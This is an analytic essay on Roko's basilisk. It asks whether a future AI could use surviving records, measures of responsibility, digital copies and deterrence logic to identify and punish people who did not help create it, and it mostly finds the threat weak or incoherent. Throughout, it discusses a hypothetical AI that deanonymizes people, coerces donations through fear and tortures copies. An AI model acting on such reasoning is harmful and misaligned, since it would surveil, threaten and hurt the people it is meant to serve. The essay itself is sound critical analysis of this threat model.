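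The hardest cases are people who wrote nothing. The basilisk punishes only people who knew about the AI and failed to help it. Clara's case is unusually easy because she answered the email, while most people who don't want to donate ignore the request. Complete bank records could show that a man made no donation, but not whether he had ever heard of the AI. He may have known nothing about it, heard about it from a friend over dinner and dismissed it, or been so impressed that he gave the friend cash to pass on. All three possibilities can leave the same records, so a search that finds nothing proves little, as with the Stasi files.

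### How errors affect the threat

Suppose the AI has records on 100 million people, 1 percent of whom are guilty by its criterion for punishment. Its test flags 95 percent of the guilty and 5 percent of everyone else. It would then flag 950,000 guilty people and 4.95 million others, so only about 16 percent of the people it flags would be guilty.

The test sounds accurate, but innocent people outnumber guilty ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces most of the findings. Lermen and colleagues use the same arithmetic for searches in which most people have no match. Let *m* be the share of people who have a match, *t* the rate at which the system finds the right one, *w* the rate at which it picks a wrong match for someone who has a right one, and *f* the rate at which it picks a match for someone who has none. Then:

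precision = *m* × *t* / (*m* × *t* + *m* × *w* + (1 − *m*) × *f*)

Setting *m* to 0.01, *t* to 0.95, *w* to 0 and *f* to 0.05 gives the 16 percent.

They estimate that their system could still find 9 percent of matches at 90 percent precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match. By this formula, *f* would then have to be about one in a million or lower. But they tested only about 5,000 profiles without a match, too few to establish a rate that low even if the system made no false matches. They note that the results vary a lot when matches are rare.

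Deterrence depends on how much a person lowers her chance of being flagged by helping. A test can therefore deter refusal even if it is wrong about 84 percent of the people it flags, an error rate that would be a scandal in a court. Suppose the AI flags Clara with probability 0.95 if she refuses and 0.05 if she helps. Her incentive to help is the penalty times the difference, or 0.90 times the penalty. An error-free test would raise this only to the full penalty.

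| | Guilty people flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are guilty | Incentive to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 95% | 5% | 16% | 0.90 × penalty |
| Two independent tests, with punishment only if both are positive | 90.25% | 0.25% | 78% | 0.90 × penalty |
| A test that barely distinguishes the groups | 95% | 80% | 1% | 0.15 × penalty |

Adding a second test spares 4.7 million innocent people but does not change the incentive. An AI that cared only about deterrence would have no reason to add one, unless punishing people took a lot of resources. The second test also has to be independent, because two tests that rely on the same forged post will make the same mistake.

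Errors completely remove Clara's incentive to help only when the two rates are equal, because helping then makes no difference to her chances. But two things could weaken the incentive well before that point.

The 5 percent is an average over all innocent people, most of whom may never have heard of the AI and are easy to clear. Someone who read about the basilisk and then gave money is much harder to distinguish from Clara, because both visited the same websites and joined the same discussions, and the donation may have left no record. If the AI wrongly flags 40 percent of such donors, their incentive to give falls to 0.55 times the penalty.

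Clara may also have an easier option than helping: leaving no trace. Suppose she could cut her chance of being flagged from 95 to 30 percent by ignoring the email and never discussing the AI. Helping would reduce it by only another 25 points and would be much harder for her. A threat that depends on records gives people a reason to keep quiet, and for many of them that may be stronger than the reason it gives them to donate.

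All these calculations assume that Clara expects the AI to run such a test and act on the result, but she can't learn from her records whether it will.

### What greater intelligence could add

Current systems can often identify people who write a lot online. Nobody has shown that a system can sort 100 million people by what they knew and did decades earlier, and that would require private records the researchers did not have. The 95 percent figure in the example is an assumption about a much more capable AI.

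Some of the assumed improvement is plausible. Claude Fable 5.2 named nearly twice as many Reddit users as Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier. More computation also helps. Desai and colleagues found that raising Fable 5.2's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting increased its accuracy from 8 to 38 percent for accounts with which it was only a little familiar, but from zero to only 8 percent for unfamiliar accounts.

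In the tests by Wen and Li, the main obstacle was finding the evidence. Once the right person appeared in the search results, the systems identified that person 91 percent of the time. But even the most successful searcher included the right person in its results for only 53 percent of interviews. A smarter AI would search better, and it might notice connections between records that no human investigator would think to compare.

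A future AI could not recover what left no trace. If a company overwrites the only copy of a file, or two people have a conversation that neither writes down and both later forget, there may be nothing left to analyze. The data processing inequality, a general result in information theory, implies that if an AI's verdict depends on Clara's conduct only through the surviving records, the verdict cannot contain more information about her conduct than the records do. When two different pasts leave identical records, even a perfect reasoner has to reach the same verdict on both.

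The AI could fill such a gap with a guess. It might know that 90 percent of people of Clara's age, income and opinions refused to give, and conclude that she probably refused too. It would often be right, but it would reach the same conclusion if she had given, so a punishment based on that guess would create no incentive for her to give.

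## What counts as having supported an AI's creation

Even an archive with nothing missing would not sort people into those who helped and those who didn't. The AI could know every sum that Clara spent in 2026 and every conversation she had, and it would still need a definition of help. A person who supported the AI might have done any of these things:

- wanted it to exist
- acted to bring it about
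- made a difference to whether it came to exist, or when
- given as much as she could

A person can easily satisfy some of these without satisfying the others. A man who hopes for the AI all his life but does nothing to help create it satisfies only the first. An engineer who dislikes AI but works on it for the salary satisfies the second and perhaps the third. A woman who has ten dollars to spare and donates all of it satisfies the fourth, but she probably makes no difference.

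Roko used the fourth criterion and applied it to people who knew about existential risks. By that standard, a millionaire who pays for an entire laboratory but keeps some money for holidays is guilty, while the woman with ten dollars is not.

### Three laboratories

Making a difference is hard to measure when several people contribute, although it sounds like the most objective of the four. For example, if three laboratories help to create the AI and any two would have been enough, no single laboratory was necessary.

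The simplest measure is counterfactual contribution, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given contributor. If any one of the three laboratories had stayed out, the other two would still have succeeded, so each laboratory's contribution is zero, even though there would be no AI without all three. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, describes the same problem with the invention of calculus. Newton and Leibniz each invented it, so neither made a counterfactual difference. Some newer measures share the problem. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) presents a measure that assigns no responsibility to either of two vehicles that drive at a third from opposite sides, and recommends measures of group responsibility for such cases.

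Sempere prefers the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. A laboratory's Shapley value is the amount its arrival adds, averaged over every order in which the laboratories could join one at a time. Three laboratories can join in six orders. In each order, the AI becomes possible when the second laboratory joins, so that laboratory gets all the credit for that order. Each laboratory comes second in two of the six orders, so each gets a third of the credit overall.

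In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern instead count the fewest other things that would have to change before a contributor became decisive. If that number is *N*, the contributor's degree of responsibility is 1/(*N* + 1). When a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote could decide the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In the laboratory case, one laboratory would have to drop out before either of the others became decisive, so each gets 1/2. Chockler (2016) says in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that this measure roughly matches how people assign responsibility.

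| Measure | Each laboratory | All three together |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual contribution | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 3/2 |

All three rows rest on the same facts. Which row the AI should use depends on what it wants the numbers for.

*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's argument that the good you do is the difference between what happens because of you and what would have happened anyway. This counterfactual measure is sensible for someone deciding where to donate next, because a project that will succeed without her doesn't need her money.

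Counterfactual credit works less well when several people choose at once. In one of Sempere's examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project worth 15 units of good, or separately fund two projects worth 10 each. The joint project needs both of them, so each can claim all 15 units and prefers it to a separate project worth 10, even though the two separate projects would produce 20 in total. The Shapley value credits each of them with 7.5 units for the joint project, which makes the separate projects look better.

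There is also a mathematical argument for the Shapley value, which is the only measure for which the shares add up to the total, equivalent contributors get equal shares, someone who never adds anything gets nothing, and the shares for two stages of work add up to the shares for the whole. But this argument only supports using the Shapley value if the judge wants all four properties. In *Shapley Revisited*, Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025) study how much each entry in a database contributes to the answer to a query. They argue that only two of the four properties are clearly desirable there, and that there is "no single valid notion of a responsibility measure".

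The properties also have awkward results in the laboratory case. If a fourth, equally capable laboratory had joined, it would get a quarter of the credit without having made success any more certain. An AI that rewarded people by Shapley value would therefore reward redundant help. The shares also depend on who counts as one contributor. If two of the original three laboratories merge, the merged company can build the AI alone, so its share rises to 1 and the remaining laboratory's falls from a third to zero, even though nobody's work has changed.

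The AI would even have to decide whether its own creation was a good thing before it could calculate anyone's share of responsibility for it. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, use the Shapley value to divide responsibility for outcomes such as a car crash. To work out what a group contributed to a bad outcome, they assume that everyone outside the group was trying to prevent it. For a good outcome, they suggest that one could assume everyone outside the group was trying to bring it about. In the case of the three laboratories, the first assumption gives each laboratory a third of the responsibility. The second gives each of them none, since the outsiders would always have built the AI anyway. A court investigating a disaster and an AI that approved of its own existence could therefore read the same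 files and divide the responsibility differently, and the files would not show which of them was right.

### Helping by accident

A safety researcher insists on six months of extra tests, and her colleagues complain that she is holding up the project. The tests uncover a fault that would have wrecked the system, and the engineers fix it. She delayed the AI by six months compared with the original schedule, but without her it would not have worked.

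Suppose a critic publishes a list of reasons why an AI's design will fail, hoping that the company will give up, but the engineers use his list to fix the design. He helped create the AI while trying to stop it, so whether he counts as a supporter or an opponent depends on whether the AI judges people by the results of their actions or by their aims.

An investor buys a stake in the company building the AI and cares only about profit. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) offer a test for whether he intended the AI to exist. Roughly, a person intends an outcome if he would not have acted had the act made no difference to that outcome. If the investor would have bought his shares for the dividends even if the AI was coming anyway, he did not intend it to exist. If he bought them only because his money would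 get the AI built and so produce the profit, he intended it as a means. His bank statement would look the same in both cases. The test depends on what he would have done in a situation that never arose, and a record of what he did can only be indirect evidence of that.

Someone who had never heard of the AI could also have helped create it. For example, the developers might have trained an early version on millions of web pages, including recipes she had posted. She would have contributed a very small amount without wanting to or knowing about it.

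### The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that AI capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

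The signers asked for the means to slow AI development rather than for a slowdown, but not all journalists reported it that way. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, wrote for CNN that the signers had urged the government to slow the pace of development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, wrote in Fortune that they wanted tools for slowing it if that ever became necessary, which is closer to the text. An AI that relied on the CNN story would misclassify every signer, or at least classify them in a way that many of them would dispute.

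Even the exact text doesn't show what a particular signer wanted. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that its wording allowed people to sign whether or not they thought the time to intervene had come. Some signers added comments, which expressed different views. Leo Gao of OpenAI called for coordination to slow down what he called a deadly race. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

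An engineer who signs the statement and also trains models is acting to bring AI about. She may want it to exist but arrive later and more safely, or she may wish it would never arrive but believe that her company will build it with or without her. If other people could have done her job equally well, her counterfactual contribution is zero. But Sempere calculates Shapley values for one employer and three equally qualified applicants, and gives each applicant about 8 percent of what the job achieves and the employer 75 percent. Her signature could also either delay the AI or help bring it about, because pacing tools might delay it by years or might prevent an accident that would have led governments to ban it.

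| | Wanted the AI | Acted to bring it about | Made a difference | Gave all they could |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Probably | Yes | Yes | No |
| Critic | No | No | Yes | No |
| Investor | At most as a means to profit | Yes | Only if nobody else would have paid | No |
| Recipe writer | No | No | Hardly any | No |
| Engineer who signed | Unclear | Yes | Depends on the measure | No |

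All five fail Roko's test in the last column. He would have excused only the recipe writer, because she didn't know.

### Blame for doing nothing

Clara's offense is an omission, and she shares it with nearly everyone alive in 2026. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if ten or more fishermen overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so each does too, and the fish die out. None of them could have expected to save the fish alone, so each has almost no blame when measured individually, even though the group is clearly at fault.

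Friedenberg and Halpern's solution is to ask how hard it would have been for the fishermen to coordinate. The group deserves little blame if its members had no common language, and a lot if they could easily have reached an agreement. The Shapley value can then divide the group's blame among its members. People who might have funded an AI in 2026 seem closer to the fishermen without a common language. Most of them had never met, and they disagreed about which project deserved the money and whether anyone should build such an AI.

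The cost of helping matters too. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Bob could save Tom only by giving up his own life. He does nothing and Tom dies. Bob's choice made all the difference, but people don't normally blame him. Their formula for the degree of blame is:

blame = *δ* × (*N* − *c*) / *N*

Here *δ* is how much the other choice would have reduced the chance of the bad outcome, and *c* is that choice's additional cost. *N* has to be larger than any cost involved, and a larger *N* makes cost count less as an excuse.

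If giving away all her spare income would have cost Clara 100 units, her blame is about 1 percent of *δ* when *N* is 101 and 99 percent when *N* is 10,000. Her bank records could establish the cost fairly well, but they cannot determine *N*. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the size of the reduction is "somewhat subjective". Roko's demand for everything a donor could spare amounts to choosing a very large *N*, so that the cost hardly reduces anyone's blame.

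### What a person knew or believed

Chockler and Halpern treat blame as responsibility averaged over the situations that a person thought possible before acting. In their example, a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor is fully responsible for the death but, judged by what he believed, he is not to blame. A lawyer might answer that the danger was well documented and the doctor should have known. Legal theories differ on whether blame depends on what a person believed, should have believed, or believed after the event.

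If Clara read about the basilisk and thought it was nonsense, she didn't believe she was refusing anything that mattered. To blame her, the AI would have to argue that she should have known better, which is hard to argue when most of the basilisk argument's first readers rejected it. The AI also couldn't cite its own existence in 2051, because Clara didn't have that evidence in 2026.

It would also need to establish what she did believe. Her browser history may show that she opened an article about the basilisk, but not that she finished it, understood it or took it seriously. Courts often infer beliefs from conduct, but her refusal fits disbelief, meanness and open defiance equally well. Her own statements are not conclusive either, since people can claim beliefs they don't hold.

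### Which AI she was supposed to help

The emailed request that Clara turned down came from one project. If a rival project built the AI that exists in 2050, her refusal may have helped the rival. If she had donated, the first project might have used her money to hire an engineer away from the rival and delay it by a few weeks. The rival's AI would then find her name on a list of donors and have a reason to count her as an opponent.

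Several companies are competing to build advanced AI, and *Pacing the Frontier* describes each as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. People also move between these companies. John Schulman, one of the signers, co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines. An AI from either company could count some of his work as help with its own creation and some as help for a competitor.

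Nobody in 2026 can know which AI project will succeed. Chockler and Halpern describe a firing squad of ten marksmen in which one has live bullets, the rest have blanks, and none knows which he has. The one with live bullets is fully responsible for the death and the others are not responsible at all, but each of the ten deserves a tenth of the blame because each took the same chance. A donor who picks one of ten equally promising AI projects is in a similar position. An AI that looked only at results would treat her gift as full support or as none, depending on whether her project succeeded, which she couldn't have known when she gave.

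Roko's wording avoids part of this difficulty, because he wrote about giving money to reduce existential risk rather than to support a particular system. But some people think the best way to reduce that risk is to slow AI down. Someone who gave every spare dollar to a campaign to slow AI down would fully meet Roko's criterion, and might delay the AI by years.

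## Whom the AI could reach: the living, the dead and copies

Suppose the AI has read the files, chosen a definition of help and found Clara guilty. If she is still alive, it can punish her directly. If she died in 2045, it can only act on what she left behind or try to build a copy of her.

### Clara at 65

The woman the AI finds in 2051 is 25 years older than the one who refused, but she has the same body and remembers much of the same life. She is the same person under nearly every theory of personal identity, so the AI needs the records only to find her.

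However, the threat ends when Clara dies. Suppose she is 40, with a 90 percent chance of living to 65, a 50 percent chance of living to 85 and no chance of living to 115. If she thinks the AI is equally likely to arrive in 2051, 2071 or 2101, when she would be those ages, her chance of being alive when it arrives is (0.9 + 0.5 + 0) / 3, or about 47 percent. The threat is then less than half as strong as it would be if she were sure to live that long.

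A man who is 80 in 2026 would be 105 in 2051 and is unlikely to live that long, so he can mostly ignore the threat. This is a problem for an argument about fundraising, because people his age often have the most money to give.

The time limit has an even stranger effect under Roko's standard, under which a donor who gives half her spare income is still guilty. Her money may make the AI arrive a little sooner, which would slightly raise the chance that she is alive for it to punish.

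If people lived longer, the AI could reach more of them. *Digital Immortality* (Turchin, 2018) recommends three ways for people alive today to benefit from a future superintelligence: living until it arrives, having their bodies frozen, or leaving enough data for it to rebuild them. Turchin is writing for people who want to come back, but a hostile AI could use the same methods. Unlike a copy rebuilt from data, a frozen body would preserve the original brain, though someone would have to be able to revive it.

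### Reputation, estate and descendants

If Clara is dead, the AI could publish her email and make her known for selfishness. It could confiscate the house she left to her daughter, or hurt the daughter. People have long asked whether acts like these can punish someone who is already dead.

Epicurus thought death cannot harm us, because once we are dead nobody is left to harm. On that view, the AI punishes only the daughter. The philosopher George Pitcher argued in 1984 that events after a person's death can harm the person who was once alive. If Clara wanted people to think well of her, and the AI ruins her name in 2051, it was already true in 2040 that her wish would fail.

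Pitcher denied that this is backward causation. He argued that if the world ended during the next presidency, the current president would already be the second-to-last. The later disaster makes that description true without changing anything that happens today. In the same way, the AI could make Clara's life one that ends in disgrace without changing anything that happened in it, though she would never feel the harm.

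A threat can work whichever of them is right, because it only has to worry Clara while she is alive. English law once stopped the heirs of traitors from inheriting, which could frighten a plotter who loved his children. But the threat depends on what the person cares about. If Clara has no children and doesn't mind what strangers say about her in 2051, the threat of punishment after her death won't worry her.

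### What a copy would need

Companies already build chatbots that imitate the dead. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) describes programs that use a dead person's data to speak in the first person, sometimes in that person's voice or with a video likeness. Microsoft received a patent for a chatbot of this kind in 2021. An AI in 2051 could easily make one of Clara and insult it all day. For this to punish Clara, three things have to be true:

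- Enough information about her survives to make a copy.
- The copy is conscious.
- Harming the copy harms Clara, or at least matters to her while she is alive.

Turchin, who hopes that such copying will work, sets out six conditions for it. Personal identity has to survive copying and tolerate errors in the copy. An AI has to appear, be superintelligent, be benevolent, and choose to resurrect people. He gives each condition a probability of one half because he has no better estimate, and multiplies them to get 1 in 64. The result depends heavily on that choice, since a probability of one tenth for each would give one in a million. The basilisk also needs a different kind of AI from Turchin's, one that brings people back in order to hurt them.

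### Whether the information survives

RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* objects that an accurate simulation of a dead person would require a huge amount of data that no longer exists and that nobody could reconstruct without reversing entropy, which is roughly a measure of disorder. When someone burns a letter, the exact motions of the smoke, heat and light may in principle preserve traces of the writing, but recovering it would mean tracking an enormous number of particles. Some of them can never be recovered. Light that left Clara's window in March 2026 will be 25 light years away by March 2051, and nothing the AI sends after it can catch up.

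Turchin accepts part of this. He estimates that describing all the connections in a brain would take about 10<sup>16</sup> bytes, while a complete record of what a person says and does in 70 years would hold about 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes. That is 5,000 times too little, so he concludes that behavior cannot reveal the brain's full wiring.

But Turchin thinks a copy needs much less information. A person who forgets most of what happened last year is still the same person, and people's brains lose cells throughout their lives. He puts conscious memory at around one gigabyte, most of which he regards as junk, and suggests that about ten megabytes of "essential memories", roughly five times the length of *War and Peace*, may be enough.

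The ten-megabyte figure is a guess about what a person could lose and still be herself. It also comes from a plan for people who want to be copied. Turchin imagines them spending up to 100 days describing themselves, on top of tests, interviews and recordings. Clara has done none of this. In *Sideloading*, Turchin and Sitelew (2024) say that a language model can already form a "relatively good model" of a person from a long list of facts. But they improve the model by asking the person to correct it, which is impossible once she is dead.

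There is also a mathematical problem. Turchin compares reconstruction to finding the rule behind a series of numbers. Given 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, most people would say that the rule is *n*² and the next number is 36. But the rule

*n*² + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5)

produces the same five numbers and then 156. We prefer the first rule because it is simpler, but there is no reason to think that Clara is the simplest mind that could have written her emails. Turchin says himself that a human mind does not meet the conditions for recovering the exact rule. He hopes instead to find one that behaves similarly enough.

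He also notes that handwriting can identify a person without showing how to reproduce the skill behind it. The same is true of language models that identify people by their prose. An archive may therefore hold enough evidence to convict Clara but far too little information to rebuild her.

### What digital twins can predict

Researchers have begun to test how well a language model can stand in for a particular person. They give the model information about her, ask it to answer questions as she would, and compare its answers with hers. They call a model used this way a digital twin.

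Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, recruited 1,052 Americans for two-hour interviews about their lives. A model then read each transcript, about 6,500 words on average, and answered 177 questions from a long-running social survey. Its answers matched the person's 69 percent of the time. People who took the survey again two weeks later matched their earlier answers 81 percent of the time, so the model did 85 percent as well as they did. Models given only a person's age, gender, race and politics did 71 percent as well.

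In games with real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger, the errors were about the same with the interviews as with the basic facts alone. This result matters more for the basilisk than the survey does, because Clara's offense was a decision about money.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran a harder test. They built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then gave the people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They scored accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to the person's, so a twin that answered 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scored 0.833. They also measured correlation, which shows whether the twins reproduced the differences between people.

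| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with the real people |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 facts such as age, income and religion | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the model hundreds of facts about a person hardly improved its accuracy over giving it none. The facts did help it tell people apart, but the final correlation was still weak, and Peng and colleagues compare it to the one between height and intelligence. Most of a 75 percent score comes from knowing how people in general answer, so the score doesn't measure how much of a person the model has captured.

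An AI working from old records wouldn't have data collected for building twins. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) came closer to that situation by using an existing German household survey. Its best twins were 78.8 percent accurate on questions left out of their data, and the best correlation was 0.59, much higher than Peng and colleagues found. One likely reason is that the test questions came from the same survey as the twins' data. The survey also had more than 900 answers per person from a single year, which few people's emails could match.

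Facebook posts are more like what the AI would find. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models the posts of 125 people and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. The posts did not consistently help. GPT-4's average error for openness to experience was 0.5 points on a five-point scale, but it was about 1.1 for the least open quarter of people and 0.2 for the most open. The model did well mainly with people who resembled its usual guess. The models tested were old or small and had fewer than 900 words per person on average, so newer ones would probably do better with a larger archive.

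Even a digital twin that predicted a person's answers perfectly would still be far from a copy of that person. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) notes that tests of twins mainly show how well they predict answers or reproduce patterns of behavior. A wife may know what her husband will order in any restaurant without having a copy of him in her head. His survey answers would not contain his memory of his first day at school, and a man with very different memories could give the same answers. If the AI filled the gaps in Clara's file with what was typical of women like her, it would torment a composite based partly on other women, even if that composite had Clara's name and email address.

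### Whether the copy is Clara

Punishing a copy would make it suffer only if it were conscious, and nobody knows whether a computer could be conscious. Turchin suggests that if computers cannot be conscious, the AI could grow a biological brain instead.

Consciousness alone wouldn't connect the copy to Clara. The copy would also have to be Clara, or matter to her as if it were. An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies points out that two people can both be conscious without either one's experience being as valuable to the other as her own is.

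The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* distinguishes psychological-continuity views from "brute-physical" views, such as the view that each of us is a biological organism. On a psychological view, a later person is Clara if that person has inherited enough of her memories, beliefs and character in the right way, whereas a bodily view requires that the person have the same living body.

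Psychological views have trouble with duplicates. If the AI makes two equally good copies, they cannot both be Clara, because they are two people and she was one. Many philosophers therefore add that a person survives only if there is just one successor. The AI could then punish Clara by making one copy but not by making two, and it is odd for her fate to depend on the number of copies.

Derek Parfit used cases of copying to argue that what matters in survival is the degree to which a person's psychology continues, not whether the survivor is the same person. He thought that if a machine destroyed his body and built an exact replica on Mars, this would be about as good as ordinary survival, whether or not the replica was really him.

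| View | A detailed copy, made after Clara's death | A sketchy copy, made from her emails and bank records |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity | May be Clara, if there is only one and records are an acceptable way to pass on a mind | Not Clara |
| Bodily continuity | Not Clara | Not Clara |
| Parfit | Matters to her about as much as her own survival | Matters to her very little |

So only the detailed copy is much of a threat, and it is the one that surviving records are least likely to support.

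*Roko's basilisk* attributes to Yudkowsky the view that another instance of you is actually you, and says the whole threat becomes meaningless for anyone who rejects this view. That goes slightly too far. According to Gurba (2023), in *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?*, the philosophers Eric Olson and David Shoemaker think that being the same individual is irrelevant to moral responsibility and to concern for oneself. Gurba disagrees, but if they are right, Clara could believe that she is her body and still dread what happens to a being with her memories.

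She might also pity the copy as she would anybody in pain. In that case, the AI could threaten to torture any conscious being and wouldn't need her records.

If the copy is not Clara, it is innocent. It may remember refusing to give, but Clara was the one who refused, in 2026, before the copy existed. Hurting the copy would therefore not be retrospective punishment.

### "You may already be a copy"

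Some defenders of the basilisk avoid the question of whether Clara should care about a copy by suggesting that she may be one. *Roko's basilisk* traces the idea to a February 2010 post by Stuart Armstrong, and notes that Roko did not use it. Turchin similarly tells people who refuse to be resurrected that there is a non-zero chance they are already replicas.

Suppose the AI runs nine copies of Clara, each of which reads the fundraising email in a simulated 2026. The original and the copies have the same thoughts, so none of them can tell which she is. If Clara considers herself equally likely to be any of the ten, she should think there is a 90 percent chance that she is a copy. If she is a copy, the AI already exists, is watching her, and will punish her next week if she refuses. Her choice would then come before the punishment and help cause it, so even a follower of CDT has a reason to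 give. If *q* is the probability that she is a copy whom the AI will punish for refusing but not for giving, she should give whenever *q* × penalty is greater than the cost of giving.

This argument requires fewer assumptions than the others. The AI doesn't have to reconstruct the historical Clara accurately, because a copy with invented memories wouldn't know they were invented. It also doesn't matter whether harming a copy harms the original, because the person who suffers is the one now making the choice. But the copies do have to be conscious, because if computed minds can't be, Clara can tell from her own consciousness that she isn't one.

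The hard part is estimating *q*. Suppose Clara thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that an AI will run a billion copies of her and punish those who refuse. She could reason that she is almost certainly the original, because the copies probably don't exist. Or she could give more weight to possibilities that contain more people in her position. The expected number of copies is 1,000 (a billion times one in a million), against one original, so this method makes the chance that she is a copy 1,000/1,001. Philosophers disagree about which method is right, and the choice changes *q* from nearly zero to nearly one.

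An AI also needs a reason to run so many copies. In *Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers doubts that our successors will want to reconstruct everyone for whom there are records. He considers leaving money in a bank account to pay them to do it, but wonders whether the financial system will still matter.

The AI could have the same doubt about itself. As *Roko's basilisk* points out, it could not prove that it was outside a simulation run by a more powerful AI, perhaps to find out whether it would torture people. An AI that took this possibility seriously might decide to leave the copies alone.

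This argument does not apply to the record-based version, which involves no copies, so Clara could not be one. She would still have a causal reason to give if she expected an AI to punish her for refusing, but she would have to believe that somebody will build it and that she will live to see it. The claim that she may be a copy removes both conditions, because a copy's AI is already running and can keep the copy alive for as long as it chooses.

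## Why an AI that already exists would punish anyone

By 2052, the AI in Clara's story has read her email, found her guilty and worked out where she lives, but it still needs a reason to punish her. Most LessWrong users who replied to Roko thought such an AI would have no reason to punish anyone.

### The incentive objection

Yudkowsky stated this incentive objection in a 2014 Reddit thread, which LessWrong's page on the basilisk reproduces. An AI that carried out the threat, he wrote, "just expends resources at no gain to itself". Step by step, the argument runs:

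1. When the AI decides whether to punish Clara, she has already refused and the AI already exists.
2. Punishing her costs something, if only electricity.
3. The AI chooses its actions only for their results.
4. Punishing her would not improve any other result that the AI cares about.

So the AI leaves her alone.

The size of the cost hardly matters. A very powerful AI might be able to punish Clara for less than a cent, but spending even that would be a waste if the punishment achieved nothing. But if the cost is that low, even a slight benefit would justify punishing her. Someone defending the basilisk therefore needs either a benefit or an AI that doesn't choose by results.

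The idea behind the objection goes back at least to Plato's *Protagoras*, in which the teacher Protagoras tells Socrates that a rational person does not punish for the sake of a past offense, since "he cannot make what was done as though it had not come to pass". Such a person punishes so that the offender, and others who see him punished, will not do wrong again. Anyone who punishes only because of the past, he says, is taking revenge like a wild beast. Plato's *Laws* gives the same reason for making a thief pay a penalty on top of compensation.

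Protagoras is trying to show that virtue can be taught, so he cares about improving the offender as well as frightening others. Riesbeck, in *Rational Action in Protagoras' Theory of Punishment and Gorgias' Palamedes*, notes that scholars disagree about whether to call this a deterrence theory. Either way, Protagoras thinks the point of punishment lies in its future benefits. A court usually has such benefits to gain, because the thief may steal again and his neighbors are watching. The incentive objection needs the further claim that the AI would gain no such benefit from punishing Clara.

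Better records would not give the AI a reason to punish Clara. Even if it had a video of her typing her refusal, the refusal would be just as far in the past, and punishing her could not change it. A good archive would make her easier to find, but punishing her would still take resources. The archive would not add any benefit to punishing her or give the AI a reason to stop caring about results.

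Yudkowsky also pointed out that an AI that profits from people's fear would rather frighten them without using resources to punish them. Any money that Clara gave out of fear would have arrived in 2026, whether or not the AI punished her in 2052, so the AI would do best if she believed a threat that it never meant to carry out.

Policy-based decision theories may avoid the objection by having the AI choose a general rule that people could have predicted. But an AI might also punish people to influence what happens afterward, which requires no unusual decision theory.

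### Frightening people who can still act

The Conversation's article on the basilisk suggests that torturing people who resisted the AI's creation would help deter insurrection. The AI would benefit after the punishment, and many people justify punishment by human courts in the same way. But the economist Reinhard Selten showed in 1978 that deterrence is harder to justify than it looks.

Selten imagined a chain with a shop in each of 20 towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain can share the market or start a price war.

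| What happens in a town | Chain's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| The rival stays out | 5 | 1 |
| The rival opens and the chain shares the market | 2 | 2 |
| The rival opens and the chain starts a price war | 0 | 0 |

A price war costs the chain 2, and each later rival it scares away is worth 3, so fighting pays off if it deters even one. In the twentieth town there is no later rival to deter, so the chain will share the market. The twentieth rival can work this out, so it will open a shop whatever the chain did before. A price war in the nineteenth town is then pointless too, because it cannot change what happens in the twentieth. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so the chain never fights. Selten accepted the logic, but admitted that in the chain's place he would fight anyway.

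The incentive objection resembles the argument about the twentieth town. The AI comes into existence only once, and after that it has no donors left to scare into creating it.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, changed Selten's game by adding a small chance that the chain likes price wars, so its rivals are slightly unsure about its payoffs. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight early, because giving in would reveal that it is ordinary, while fighting leaves its rivals unsure. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts published a similar model the same year.

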